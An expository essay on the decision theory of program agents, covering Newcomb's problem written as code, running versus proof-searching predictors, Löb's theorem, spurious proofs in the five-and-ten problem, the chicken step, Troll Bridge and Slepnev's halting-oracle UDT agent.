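# Predictors that prove facts about an agent and predictors that run it

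## Newcomb's problem as a program, and two ways to predict a choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts what it will do. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and if it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves that box empty. The agent knows these rules, and nothing that happens after the forecast changes what the boxes hold.

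| | Agent takes the opaque box only | Agent takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor forecast one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Predictor forecast two-boxing | $0 | $1,000 |

Philosophers have argued about the problem since Robert Nozick published an analysis of it in 1969. In each row of the table, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, and the row is already settled when the agent chooses. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by its effects, therefore recommends taking both boxes. Defenders of one-boxing answer that with a good predictor, hardly anyone ends up in the top right or bottom left cell. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) stress in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that the predictor does not have to be perfect for this. If it is right with probability p whatever the agent does, one-boxers receive p × $1,000,000 on average and two-boxers receive (1 − p) × $1,000,000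 + $1,000, so one-boxers do better on average when p exceeds 0.5005. At 90 percent accuracy, the averages are $900,000 and $101,000.

The traditional version of Newcomb's problem does not specify how the predictor works. If the agent and the predictor are both computer programs, the predictor can run the agent's program to see what it outputs, or it can prove in a formal system what the output must be. The two methods give the same prediction for many agents. They can differ when the agent's choice depends on what the predictor does, because the agent is then reasoning about the prediction method itself. Changing only the method can therefore change how much money the agent receives.

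The questions took this form around 2010, in emails and posts among Gary Drescher, Wei Dai, Vladimir Slepnev and others who wanted a decision theory exact enough to write as a program. Game theorists had reached them earlier by studying players that read each other's code before they move. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces this work from Binmore, Howard and McAfee to Tennenholtz.

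### The problem as a program

Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010) represents the whole situation, including the boxes, as a single world program, U, which takes no input and returns a payoff. The agent is a subprogram, A, which returns 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. The predictor is a subprogram, P, which returns the predicted choice as 1 or 2.

```
U():
    if P() = 1:   opaque = 1,000,000
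    otherwise:    opaque = 0

    if A() = 1:   return opaque
    otherwise:    return opaque + 1,000
```

A has access to the source code of U, which includes the code of P and of A itself. A program can contain its own source code through a standard technique called quining, and a theorem of Kleene's guarantees that this always works. The problem therefore involves no hidden information. U also takes no input and uses no randomness, so it returns the same number every time.

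It is slightly odd to say that A chooses, because the number U returns is a constant, like the hundredth digit of π, and A is part of the calculation that fixes it. Slepnev wanted to write an A that makes this constant as large as possible for many different U, without knowing in advance which U it will be part of. Such an agent can be deterministic and still consider its options, as long as it has not yet worked out which one it will take.

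In the simplest version, P just calls A. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) uses this version, with one call to A to fill the boxes and another to make the choice. The same program with the same (empty) input gives the same answer both times, so U can't return two of the payoffs in the table, 1,001,000 and 0, whatever code stands in for A. U returns 1,000,000 if A returns 1, and 1,000 if A returns 2.

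Causal decision theory nonetheless needs those two cells, because it evaluates an action by changing the agent's act and holding fixed everything the act does not cause, including the forecast. Soares and Fallenstein object that this neglects the logical constraint that two runs of one algorithm cannot differ, even though neither causes the other. They favour updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent picks a policy, a rule from observations to actions, before it takes its observations into account. It evaluates each policy by supposing that its own algorithm outputs that policy wherever the algorithm runs, including inside a predictor. In the plain Newcomb problem there is nothing to observe, so only this supposition matters.

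None of this refutes the two-boxer. Many decision theorists hold that defecting against an exact copy of oneself in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is rational, and they can treat the program version of Newcomb's problem the same way, as a case in which irrational agents happen to get rich. But once the problem is written as code, both camps can compute the number U returns for a given A, and Slepnev and those who followed him compare agents by that number.

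### Running the agent and proving facts about it

A running predictor executes the agent's program and uses what comes out. It may do so without limit, as when P simply calls A, or for a fixed number of steps N:

```
P():
    run A for at most N steps
    if A has returned an answer:   return that answer
    otherwise:                     return 2
```

A proving predictor never executes A. It goes through the proofs of some formal system S, a fixed set of axioms and rules, and looks for one that ends in a statement about A's output:

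```
P():
    for every proof in S of length at most k:
        if it is a proof of "A() = 1":   return 1
    return 2
```

The last line of each program is the default, the prediction P makes when the run does not finish or the search finds nothing. Here the default is two-boxing, but a designer could have chosen one-boxing, and for some agents that choice determines the payoff. For example, an agent that idles for N + 1 steps and then returns 1 is a one-boxer, but the running predictor with limit N leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets nothing.

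A predictor that runs the agent needs the agent's code and at least as much time as the agent takes, but no axioms. If the run finishes, the prediction is right without further assumptions. The method can fail when the agent also runs the predictor. P starts A, A starts P, P starts A again, and neither ever returns unless a step limit or something else stops the loop. Barasz and colleagues give this regress as the reason for not basing their cooperative programs on simulation.

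A proving predictor also needs the code, but reasons about it as text. It needs axioms and a limit on its search for a proof, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length: in a language of 50 symbols, there are 50^k strings of length k to check. How long A takes to run matters much less. Suppose A adds up the first trillion prime numbers, throws the sum away and returns 1. A running predictor has to do the whole addition, while a proving predictor needs only a few lines to establish that the loop ends and that A then returns 1. A predictor with little computing power can therefore use proofs to predict an agent with a great deal of it, which is the setting of the problem "agent simulates predictor" (ASP).

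A predictor that searches without limit for proofs in ordinary arithmetic finds everything that a running predictor would. If A halts and returns 1, the record of its run can be converted into a proof that A() = 1. Such a proof is at least about as long as the run, so it helps only a predictor that could run A anyway, and the interesting proofs are shorter than the run.

However, failing to find a proof is only weak evidence about what the agent does. "A() = 2" can be false even if S has no short proof of "A() = 1", and the proving predictor above treats an agent that provably two-boxes the same as one about which it has found nothing. A step-limited run that times out is also inconclusive, but the remedy is to allow more steps. It is harder to tell whether a longer proof search would have succeeded, particularly when A's behaviour depends on what the search finds.

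### Formal systems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a computer can decide whether a given formula is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and its length is the number of symbols in it. A computer can therefore check any proof and list all proofs up to a given length. The later cases use Peano arithmetic (PA) most often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives its axioms as a few basic facts about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, together with the principle of induction for every formula of the language. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is far stronger and suffices for practically all ordinary mathematics.

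PA is about natural numbers only, but Gödel showed how to code formulas and proofs as numbers, and programs can be coded the same way (any program on a disk is already one long binary number). "Program A returns 1" can therefore be written as a statement about numbers, and so can "there is a proof of this formula in PA". If P is a sentence, □P is the sentence of arithmetic which states that P has a proof in PA, and □ₖP states that P has a proof of length at most k.

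Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes □P from S ⊢ P, since the two are easy to confuse. S ⊢ P is a statement we make from outside the system S, saying that S proves P, whereas □P is a sentence inside S that can serve as a premise or appear under another box, as in □□P. The distinction matters for programs that reason about proof searches, because an agent working out what a proving predictor will do is trying to prove sentences that contain boxes.

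A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless to a predictor because it proves every sentence, including both "A() = 1" and "A() = 2". A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. For example, assuming PA is consistent, adding the false axiom that PA is inconsistent produces a system that is consistent but not sound. The new system proves that a program that searches for a contradiction in PA, and stops when it finds one, will eventually stop, although the program actually runs forever.

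The agent determines how much of this a proving predictor requires. If A is sure to halt, the predictor's proof system only needs to be consistent. Any sufficiently strong system can prove A's actual output by writing out A's run step by step, so also proving a different output would make it inconsistent. If A may fail to halt, as the contradiction-hunter does, a consistent system can still prove that A produces an output when it never does.

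### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

The symbol ⊥ stands for an obvious falsehood such as 0 = 1, so the sentence ¬□⊥ means that the system has no proof of 0 = 1, which is to say that it is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent system containing a modest amount of arithmetic proves this sentence about itself. A different system may still prove it. For example, ZFC proves that PA is sound and therefore consistent, but ZFC proves its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

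One might still hope that a system could endorse its own proofs piecemeal. PA cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, but perhaps it can prove □P → P, "if P is provable, then P", for each harmless P separately. Löb's theorem shows how little of this is possible:

*If S proves □P → P, then S proves P.*

So S can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for sentences P that it also proves. Gödel's second theorem is the case P = ⊥, because □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that S is consistent. If S proves its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1.

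Löb's theorem answered a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability and shown that it is true and unprovable if the system is consistent. Henkin asked about a sentence H equivalent to its own *provability*. H is true if it is provable and false if it is not, and neither case is obviously contradictory. Martin Löb settled the question three years later, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts. Since S proves □H → H, his theorem implies that S proves H.

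Critch's *Löb's Theorem for implicit reasoning in natural language* gives an everyday counterpart to Löb's theorem. You hope to be invited to a party, and the host tells you only that if you are implicitly invited, then you are invited. Here "implicitly" means that the invitation follows by reasoning from what you know. The message makes "you are invited" true if you can derive it, and by Löb's argument you can, even though the message does not appear to invite anyone. Critch cautions that arguments in ordinary language are not theorems, and that a real guest may well remain unconvinced.

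The derivation is short. It rests on three properties of the box, which hold for PA and for any stronger system of the usual kind:

- (a) If S proves P, then S proves □P. (A computer can check the proof, and S can reproduce the check.)
- (b) S proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). (Two proofs can be joined into one.)
- (c) S proves □P → □□P. (Property (a), carried out inside S.)

The proof also uses Gödel's diagonal lemma, the logical relative of quining, which lets us construct a sentence provably equivalent to any chosen statement about its own code. The lemma gives us a sentence Ψ for which S proves Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P). In the party example, Ψ is "if this sentence is implicit, then you are invited". If S proves □P → P, which is the host's message, then S also proves each of the following lines.

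1. □Ψ → □(□Ψ → P), from the construction of Ψ with (a) and (b).
2. □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □P), from line 1 with (b).
3. □Ψ → □□Ψ, by (c).
4. □Ψ → □P, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □Ψ → P, from line 4 and the assumption □P → P.
6. Ψ, because line 5 is what Ψ is equivalent to.
7. □Ψ, from line 6 by (a).
8. P, from lines 5 and 7.

The proof first uses the assumption about P at line 5. Critch's *Löb's Lemma* treats the earlier lines as a separate result, which holds for any P: a proof of Ψ would yield a proof of P, and conversely. On that account, Ψ has no content beyond P, and most of the theorem's strangeness is in lines 1 to 4, before anything is assumed about P.

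Löb's theorem can predict what some programs return without running them. For example, a program Q could search through all the proofs of PA in order of length and return 1 if it finds a proof that Q returns 1. Let P be the sentence "Q returns 1". If P has a proof, the search will reach it and Q will return 1. PA can prove this from Q's code, so PA ⊢ □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, so the search finds a proof and Q returns 1. Running Q would eventually give the same answer. Q is in effect a proving predictor that predicts its own output and can make its prediction come true. As Critch's *Open technical problem* puts it, if people believe that believing a prophecy would make it come true, they will believe the prophecy.

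This is why a theorem from 1955 appears throughout the decision theory of programs. In an introduction that MIRI's *New report* (2015) reprints, Patrick LaVictoire of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says the theorem appears so often because it captures the basic self-reference of an algorithm treating its own output as part of the world. Q searches without limit, which no real predictor can do. A bounded version of the theorem, with its own conditions, applies to searches that stop at length k.

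### Agents that learn and agents that search for proofs

Some agents reach their choice by learning. A reinforcement learner meets the same problem many times, receives the payoff as a reward after each round, and shifts towards the actions that have brought the highest payoffs so far. It does not need to know the code of U. The other learning agents in the later cases are built on logical inductors, which are programs that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and improve them as they get more computing time. Levine describes these probabilities as prices. On day n each sentence trades at some price between 0 and 1, while a slow process of deduction keeps proving more sentences. By definition, no trader who computes in polynomial time and risks only a bounded sum can make unbounded profits at a logical inductor's prices. An agent can use these prices instead of proofs by estimating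 the payoff conditional on "A() = 1" and on "A() = 2" and taking the action with the higher estimate.

The proof-based agent has no estimates. In the form that Slepnev gave it in 2010, it searches for theorems that link its actions to payoffs, and acts on the best one:

```
A():
    best = nothing found;  answer = default action
    for every proof in S of length at most m:
        if it proves "if A() = a, then U() = u" for some a and u,
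        and u is higher than best:
            best = u;  answer = a
    return answer
```

When this agent faces the Newcomb problem whose predictor simply calls A, there is no regress of programs running each other, because A reads the code of U and never executes it. A's search soon finds two theorems. If A() = 1, then both calls in U return 1, the opaque box holds the million, and U returns 1,000,000. If A() = 2, then the box is empty and U returns 1,000. Both proofs use only the code of U, without any facts about how A works inside. If m is large enough to cover them, the agent returns 1 and U returns 1,000,000.

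The search cannot find a misleading proof, such as one that two-boxing pays two million. Let "if A() = a, then U() = u" be the theorem with the highest payoff that the search finds. The agent then returns a, which makes the theorem's premise true, so if S is sound, U returns u. Since the search has found the easy proof about one-boxing, u is at least 1,000,000. Only a one-boxer gets that much in this problem, so a is 1. Consistency of S is again enough, because A and U both halt. The theorem about two-boxing is true only because its premise is false. The agent has considered an action that it was never going to take, and this led to no contradiction.

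The agent cannot use the same argument to conclude that A() ≠ 2 and then derive absurdities about two-boxing, because the argument assumes that S is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem S does not prove its own consistency. A reader raised almost the same question under *What a reduction of "could" could look like* and gave this answer. When proof length is limited, there is another way to prove that A() = 1, which is to write out A's whole search line by line. But that search covers every proof up to length m, so the transcript is far longer than m and A's search does not reach it.

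Soares and Fallenstein give a variant that goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and, for each payoff, through the available policies. It returns the first policy that PA proves yields the payoff being considered, or the first policy on its list if no such proof exists for any payoff. Their version sets no limit on proof length, so it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a given program ever stops. They offer it as a definition of a good choice, not as a program to run. They also point out that both versions have the advantage that nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are in U. If the predictor runs a rewritten program that provably returns the same value as A, the search can discover this, and the agent one-boxes as before.

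This safeguard covers only the action that the agent takes. The search can still find a theorem about the other action that holds only because its premise is false. The proof of such a theorem is called a spurious proof. Spurious proofs do no harm in the Newcomb problem above, because the agent checks every proof up to length m and keeps the highest payoff. But an agent that stops at the first payoff it finds for each action may find a proof that one-boxing pays nothing and two-box for that reason, which makes the premise false and the theorem true. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* guards against this by adding a rule called the chicken step, under which the agent immediately takes any action that S proves it will not take.

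## How a proof about itself can lead an agent to the worse action

An agent can find a spurious proof whenever it proves things about its own choice, even if there is no predictor and it is only choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses this five-and-ten problem to show how a valid proof can lead an agent to take the $5.

The world program returns the value of the bill that the agent takes. The agent looks for a proof that the $5 bill pays more, and takes the $10 bill if it finds none:

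```
U():
    if A() = 10:   return 10
    if A() = 5:    return 5

A():
    search for a long time for proofs in PA of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
    if a proof turns up with x greater than y:   return 5
    otherwise:                                   return 10
```

If the search runs long enough, it succeeds and the agent takes the $5, even though the $10 bill pays more. Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The following argument from the code of A and U can be carried out in PA.

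1. Suppose □P, meaning that P has a proof.
2. P has x = 5 and y = 0, so A's search finds a proof with x greater than y, and A returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. "A() = 10" is false, and a conditional with a false premise is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

So P has a proof, the search finds it, and the agent takes the $5. The sentences "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 10 then U() = 1,000,000" are both true, because A() is not 10. The agent's mistake is to treat such a conditional as a forecast of what it would get by taking the $10. Thinking for longer does not help, because the proof is correct and the agent never takes the $10 to find out what it would get.

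Line 2 assumes the search is long enough to reach the proof. For an agent with a finite search, the argument needs the bounded version of Löb's theorem, from Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

### Why the order of the search matters

The same argument does not lead the agent to the $10 by proving the opposite sentence, "if A() = 10 then U() = 10, and if A() = 5 then U() = 0". This agent never acts on a proof that favours the $10, and takes the $10 only when it has found no proof that favours the $5. A proof of the opposite sentence would therefore not make that sentence true, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

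Demski and Garrabrant admit that this asymmetry is a slight cheat. A more natural agent would look for proofs about both bills and take the better one, and its choice would depend on which proofs it found first. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out this dependence for agents with a halting oracle. For each action, such an agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves the action yields. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

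Suppose the agent tests $0 first for the $10 bill, and $5 first for the $5 bill. PA can then argue as follows.

1. Suppose PA proves A() ≠ 10.
2. Then PA also proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 0", because the premise is refutable.
3. The agent tests $0 first for the $10 bill, so it records $0.
4. For the $5 bill it records $5, which follows from the code of U.
5. So the agent takes the $5, and A() ≠ 10.
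6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A() ≠ 10 without the supposition in line 1.

Line 3 depends on the order in which the agent tests payoffs. If the agent tested $10 first for the $10 bill, it would record $10, since PA can prove that payoff from the code of U, and the argument would stop there. For the argument to work, a proof of the bad payoff must exist, and PA must also be able to show that the agent reaches that payoff before the good one.

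Benson-Tilsen proves that, for every action, the agent records either the true payoff or the first payoff on its list. If ties go to the $10 bill, the general theorem implies that the agent takes the $5 bill exactly when the first payoff it tests for the $10 bill is below both $5 and the first payoff it tests for the $5 bill.

Taking short proofs first works in the plain five-and-ten problem, where both payoffs follow from the code of U in a few lines, but it can fail when the world program is more complicated. Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too, and that they hardly grow as the program becomes more complicated, because they can bypass the complicated part.

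### A proof searcher that misleads its agent

Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, illustrated this danger in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). His agent checks a proof it receives from another program, Q, rather than searching for proofs itself. In the world program, action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10.

```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1:   return 5
    otherwise:       return 10

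A(proof):
    if it is a valid proof, for some a and u, that
        "if A(Q()) = a then U() = u, and if A(Q()) ≠ a then U() ≤ u":
        return a
    otherwise:   decide in some other way
```

Let X be the sentence "if A(Q()) = 1 then U() = 5, and if A(Q()) ≠ 1 then U() ≤ 5". Q searches through all proofs until it finds one of X, then passes it to the agent A. If X has a proof, Q finds it, A accepts it and returns 1, U returns 5, and X is true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore finds its proof, and the agent takes the action that yields 5.

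The agent checks every proof it receives, and all of them are valid. Nesov observed in a comment that Q differs from an ordinary searcher only in ignoring the natural proofs, which follow what U does with each action. Because the agent acts on whatever Q finds, ignoring those proofs is enough to make the conclusion of Q's preferred proof true. So an agent can't rely on a source of proofs just because the proofs are correct.

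A searcher could also behave like Q by accident. Suppose U performs a long and complicated computation before it returns 10. The natural proof that the better action yields 10 has to cover the whole computation, while the spurious proof for action 1 stays about as short as before. An agent that starts with the action that seems likely to have the shorter proof may stop at the spurious one. Slepnev adds that if the long computation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent might choose correctly for the same bad reason.

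### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is Slepnev's 2010 agent, which searches every proof up to a fixed length and keeps the highest payoff. But *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* calls the length limit a magic constant, because nothing in the world program U determines what it should be. If U contains a long computation, a limit that was high enough before may exclude the natural proof.

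Nesov's chicken step rules out spurious proofs of every length. Suppose PA proved "if A() = 10 then U() = 0". PA also proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" from the code of U, so it would prove A() ≠ 10. The chicken step would then make the agent take the $10, and PA would have proved something false, which is impossible if PA is sound.

Agents that test payoffs from best to worst get the same protection without a separate rule. If PA proved that such an agent would not take an action, PA would also prove, vacuously, that the action yields the best possible payoff, so the agent would have a reason to take it. Benson-Tilsen shows that for the oracle agents described above, starting every action's list at the highest possible payoff is the only way to guarantee the best choice whatever the actual payoffs are.

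This protection has several drawbacks. The agent has to know that no proof of any length exists, which is why the 2011 version uses a halting oracle. Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfying that the agent sabotages its own self-knowledge, and says it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its source code would keep the rule. An agent that works with probabilities also needs some substitute for "PA proves that I will not do this". The obvious substitute is to take any action that has probability 0, but this may only raise the probability of such actions to an infinitesimal.

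Slepnev, again with help from Nesov, designed another agent that needs neither an oracle nor a fixed limit. It lets the proofs it finds determine how much further to look:

1. Search for proofs of "if A() = a then U() = u" until every action a has at least one.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found. Search all proofs shorter than 10^L for one of "A() ≠ a", and if there is one, return a.
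3. Otherwise, return the action with the best payoff from step 1.

Suppose step 1 found a spurious proof that the $10 bill pays $0. In a simple problem, the natural proof that it pays $10 is far shorter than 10^L. Combining the two gives a proof of A() ≠ 10 that is short enough for step 2 to find, so the agent takes the $10. PA would then have proved a false statement, A() ≠ 10, so if PA is sound, step 1 never finds the spurious proof.

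The agent in effect protects the first proof it finds against any rival whose length is within a wide margin. This fails if the spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the natural one. Slepnev thought it was probably possible to construct such problems, but had not found any. The guarantee also depends on how U is written, so it may not hold for another program that returns the same value. The agent is more a mathematical model than something to run, because after finding a proof of 1,000 symbols it would have to search proofs of up to 10^1000 symbols.

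Adding a little randomness to the agent's choice would keep it from proving what it will do, but there are objections to this fix. Slepnev points out that in Newcomb's problem, if the agent and its copy inside the predictor draw separate random numbers, a random departure by one is no evidence about what the other does. If they must share one number, whoever wrote the problem has told the agent where its copy is. Demski and Garrabrant object that uncertainty lets the agent treat an alternative as possible but doesn't ensure that it imagines that alternative realistically. For example, an agent that almost always goes left may believe it could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would then expect going right to come with all the other effects of a malfunction, and could go left for that reason alone.

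### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which the chicken step itself produces this kind of reasoning. In the story version, Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), an agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the first version, a bad reason means that the agent's axioms are inconsistent. The agent can also take a worse route that avoids the bridge.

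| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent crosses | +10 | −10 |
| Agent does not cross | 0 | 0 |

The agent uses PA and tests payoffs from best to worst, so it has the protection of the chicken step. It crosses if PA proves that crossing yields +10. Otherwise, it stays if PA proves that staying yields +10. It then does the same for a payoff of 0, first for crossing and then for staying, and it stays if PA proves none of the four statements.

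Let C be the sentence "if A crosses, then U = −10". PA can prove each step of the following argument.

1. Suppose □C.
2. Suppose also that A crosses.
3. By A's code, PA must have proved that crossing yields +10 or that it yields 0.
4. By line 1, PA also proves that crossing yields −10. The payoffs conflict, so PA proves that A does not cross.
5. PA then proves, vacuously, that crossing yields +10. It also proves that it has this proof.
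6. By A's code, such a proof makes A cross, so PA proves that A crosses.
7. Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other, so PA is inconsistent.
8. A has crossed and PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and U = −10.
9. Dropping the supposition in line 2, C holds. Therefore □C → C.
10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

PA also proves that staying yields 0. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove a better payoff for crossing, because a proof that crossing yields +10 or 0 would conflict with C and trigger lines 4 to 7 again. The agent therefore stays and gets 0, while a program that crossed without proving anything would get 10.

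In his own wording of the argument, Demski applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. Stuart Armstrong objected that this is not valid in general, since "if A, then □B → B" does not imply "if A, then B". The argument above avoids this problem by applying the theorem to C as a whole, after discharging both suppositions.

Lines 5 and 6 use the chicken step. It prevents PA from proving that the agent stays, so PA cannot rule out crossing. But PA proves that if the agent crosses, then PA is inconsistent, in which case the troll strikes.

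Eisenstat's original version, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has no troll and uses payoffs of 10, 0 and 5. It was a reply to Scott Garrabrant, who had conjectured that proof lengths could identify genuine counterfactuals. Under his conjecture, if PA proves "if φ then ψ" but cannot prove "if φ then not ψ", or needs a much longer proof to do so, then ψ should be what would really happen if φ were true. In Eisenstat's example, the conjecture implies that if the agent took the risky action, it would get 0 and PA would be inconsistent.

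The example also works when the agent searches only proofs up to length n. The proof that the risky action yields 0 then has length about log n, while every proof that it yields 10 is longer than n. If the agent accepted the payoff with the much shorter proof, it would therefore be wrong. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes a revised form of the conjecture, which Eisenstat also refuted.

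### An agent that uses probabilities

The first version does not show that the agent makes a bad choice, since no proof-based agent can establish that its axioms are consistent. One might expect an agent that weighs risks to do better, by judging an inconsistency unlikely and crossing. In Demski's second version, the agent assigns probability 0 to every sentence that its logic refutes and follows these rules:

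- If the probability of crossing is 0, cross.
- If the probability of not crossing is 0, do not cross.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected payoff, and stay if they are equal.

The first two rules restate the chicken step in terms of probability. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule.

Suppose that C, defined as before, has a proof. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It must have crossed either under the first rule or because crossing had the higher expected payoff. But the agent's probabilities respect proofs, so its expected payoff for crossing is −10, below the 0 for staying. It therefore crossed under the first rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and U = −10. This shows □C → C, and Löb's theorem gives C. The agent is therefore certain that crossing gives −10, and it stays.

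The size of the loss makes no difference. Suppose the explosion had a payoff of only −0.000001 and the agent assigned a one-in-a-million probability to crossing for a bad reason. An ordinary expected-value calculation would put the value of crossing at almost 10. This agent values crossing at −0.000001 and stays, because the proof fixes the payoff given that it crosses, whatever probability the agent assigns to the bad reason.

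Demski says the argument works even though real agents do not know all the consequences of their axioms. It needs only an agent that accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. A commenter objected that "provable" must then mean "within reach of the agent's search", and that Löb's theorem does not cover this meaning. Demski pointed to Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, but conceded that the argument then needs extra assumptions, because a limited search might miss the proof.

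Making the agent occasionally cross at random is not enough either, because the troll can treat random exploration as another bad reason for crossing. Demski also reports, without giving the proof, that an agent built on a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each round, and then stop once it finds the argument.

### Whether refusing to cross is a mistake

Eisenstat objects that the agent reasons causally backwards. Its proof search causes its action, but the agent starts from the action, infers what the search must have found, and concludes that PA is inconsistent. Someone watching the agent cross could fairly make that inference. But when we ask what an action would bring about, we normally hold its causes fixed and follow only its effects, and crossing a bridge does not affect whether PA is consistent.

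Demski compares the reasoning to that of a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player thinks that only poor players put their queen in danger, that a poor player would make mistakes afterward, and that the sacrifice must therefore fail. The player thinks the move is bad only because they expect those mistakes, and they expect the mistakes only because they think the move is bad.

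Defenders of the agent reply that it is right about what kind of agent it is. It crosses only if it has proved that crossing is worthwhile. Such a proof would show that its logic is consistent, and only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency. One reader of *Troll Bridge* compared the agent to one that acts only when it is sure its logic is consistent. That agent would never act, but the fault would be its lack of certainty, not its reasoning. On this view, the agent in *Troll Bridge* has correctly worked out that its crossing would mean its axioms are inconsistent, without claiming to control arithmetic.

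This defence is persuasive for the proof-based agent, which has no way to take a calculated risk, and Demski came close to granting it. It is much weaker for the agent that uses probabilities. That agent can take risks, and its only reason to be certain of disaster is an argument that works only because the agent accepts it. The best remaining defence is that the argument is valid, and that an agent which respects proofs cannot expect anything but disaster. Demski accepts this but concludes that an agent that crosses must be able to expect one payoff from an action even when its logic proves that the action leads to another. Demski would have agents learn such expectations from the results of similar past actions instead of deducing them.

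Armstrong doubted that so much should depend on details of the agent's code, such as what it does by default. Demski replied that the troll can be changed to match the agent. For example, if the probabilistic agent crosses when the expected payoffs are equal, the troll can punish crossing on a tie as well, and the same proof still works. One could object that the troll is then designed for each agent. Demski conceded that the problem may be too hard, and that we may have to accept agents that are vulnerable to it. Dropping the chicken step to avoid the troll would bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which are far more common than trolls.

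## A predictor that runs the agent

The troll in *Troll Bridge* punishes an agent for its reason for crossing. A predictor that runs the agent to the end reacts only to the agent's output, and against such a predictor the chicken step works as intended. The world program for this version of Newcomb's problem calls A twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to make the choice:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:   opaque = 1,000,000
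    otherwise:    opaque = 0

    if A() = 1:   return opaque
    otherwise:    return opaque + 1,000
```

The one-line program "return 1" gets $1,000,000 here, as a reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* pointed out. But it would also return 1 in a problem where action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10. Slepnev's agent is meant for many different U, so it has to work out from the code of U which action yields more, without running U, because that would run A again.

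### An agent with a halting oracle

Slepnev's agent uses a halting oracle to find out what a formal system S, such as PA, can prove about U. To check whether S proves a given sentence, the agent describes a program that searches through all the proofs of S for a proof of that sentence and halts if it finds one. It then queries the oracle, which determines in a single step whether the program ever halts.

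```
A():
    1. if S proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a:   return a
    2. for each action a:
           find a payoff u such that S proves "if A() = a then U() = u"
           if there is none:   give up
    3. return the action with the highest payoff from step 2
```

The oracle only has to handle ordinary programs. A can't query it about whether A returns 1, because A calls the oracle, and a halting oracle cannot answer every question about programs that call it. A proof search makes no such calls, so the oracle can always determine whether the search halts.

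S still has to prove sentences about A, so it needs some axiom about how the oracle behaves. Slepnev thought a very weak one would be enough for Newcomb's problem, namely that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. This lets S prove that the two calls to A return the same action.

If S is sound, the agent one-boxes:

1. S proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000". Both follow from the code of U, whatever the code of A is.
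2. S proves neither A() ≠ 1 nor A() ≠ 2, because the chicken step would make either sentence false.
3. S therefore proves no second payoff for either action, as in the five-and-ten problem. Step 2 of the agent finds exactly 1,000,000 and 1,000, so the agent returns 1 and U returns 1,000,000.

The same reasoning applies to a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, where the world program also calls A twice. S proves what each player gets if both cooperate and if both defect, and the agent cooperates.

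Slepnev first wrote that a misleading proof would make S inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected. S would be inconsistent only if it also proved which action A really takes. For an ordinary program that halts, S can prove this by writing out the run. But a run of this agent may include answers from the oracle that S has no proof of some sentence. S cannot prove that such an answer is correct, because it would then prove its own consistency, since an inconsistent system proves every sentence.

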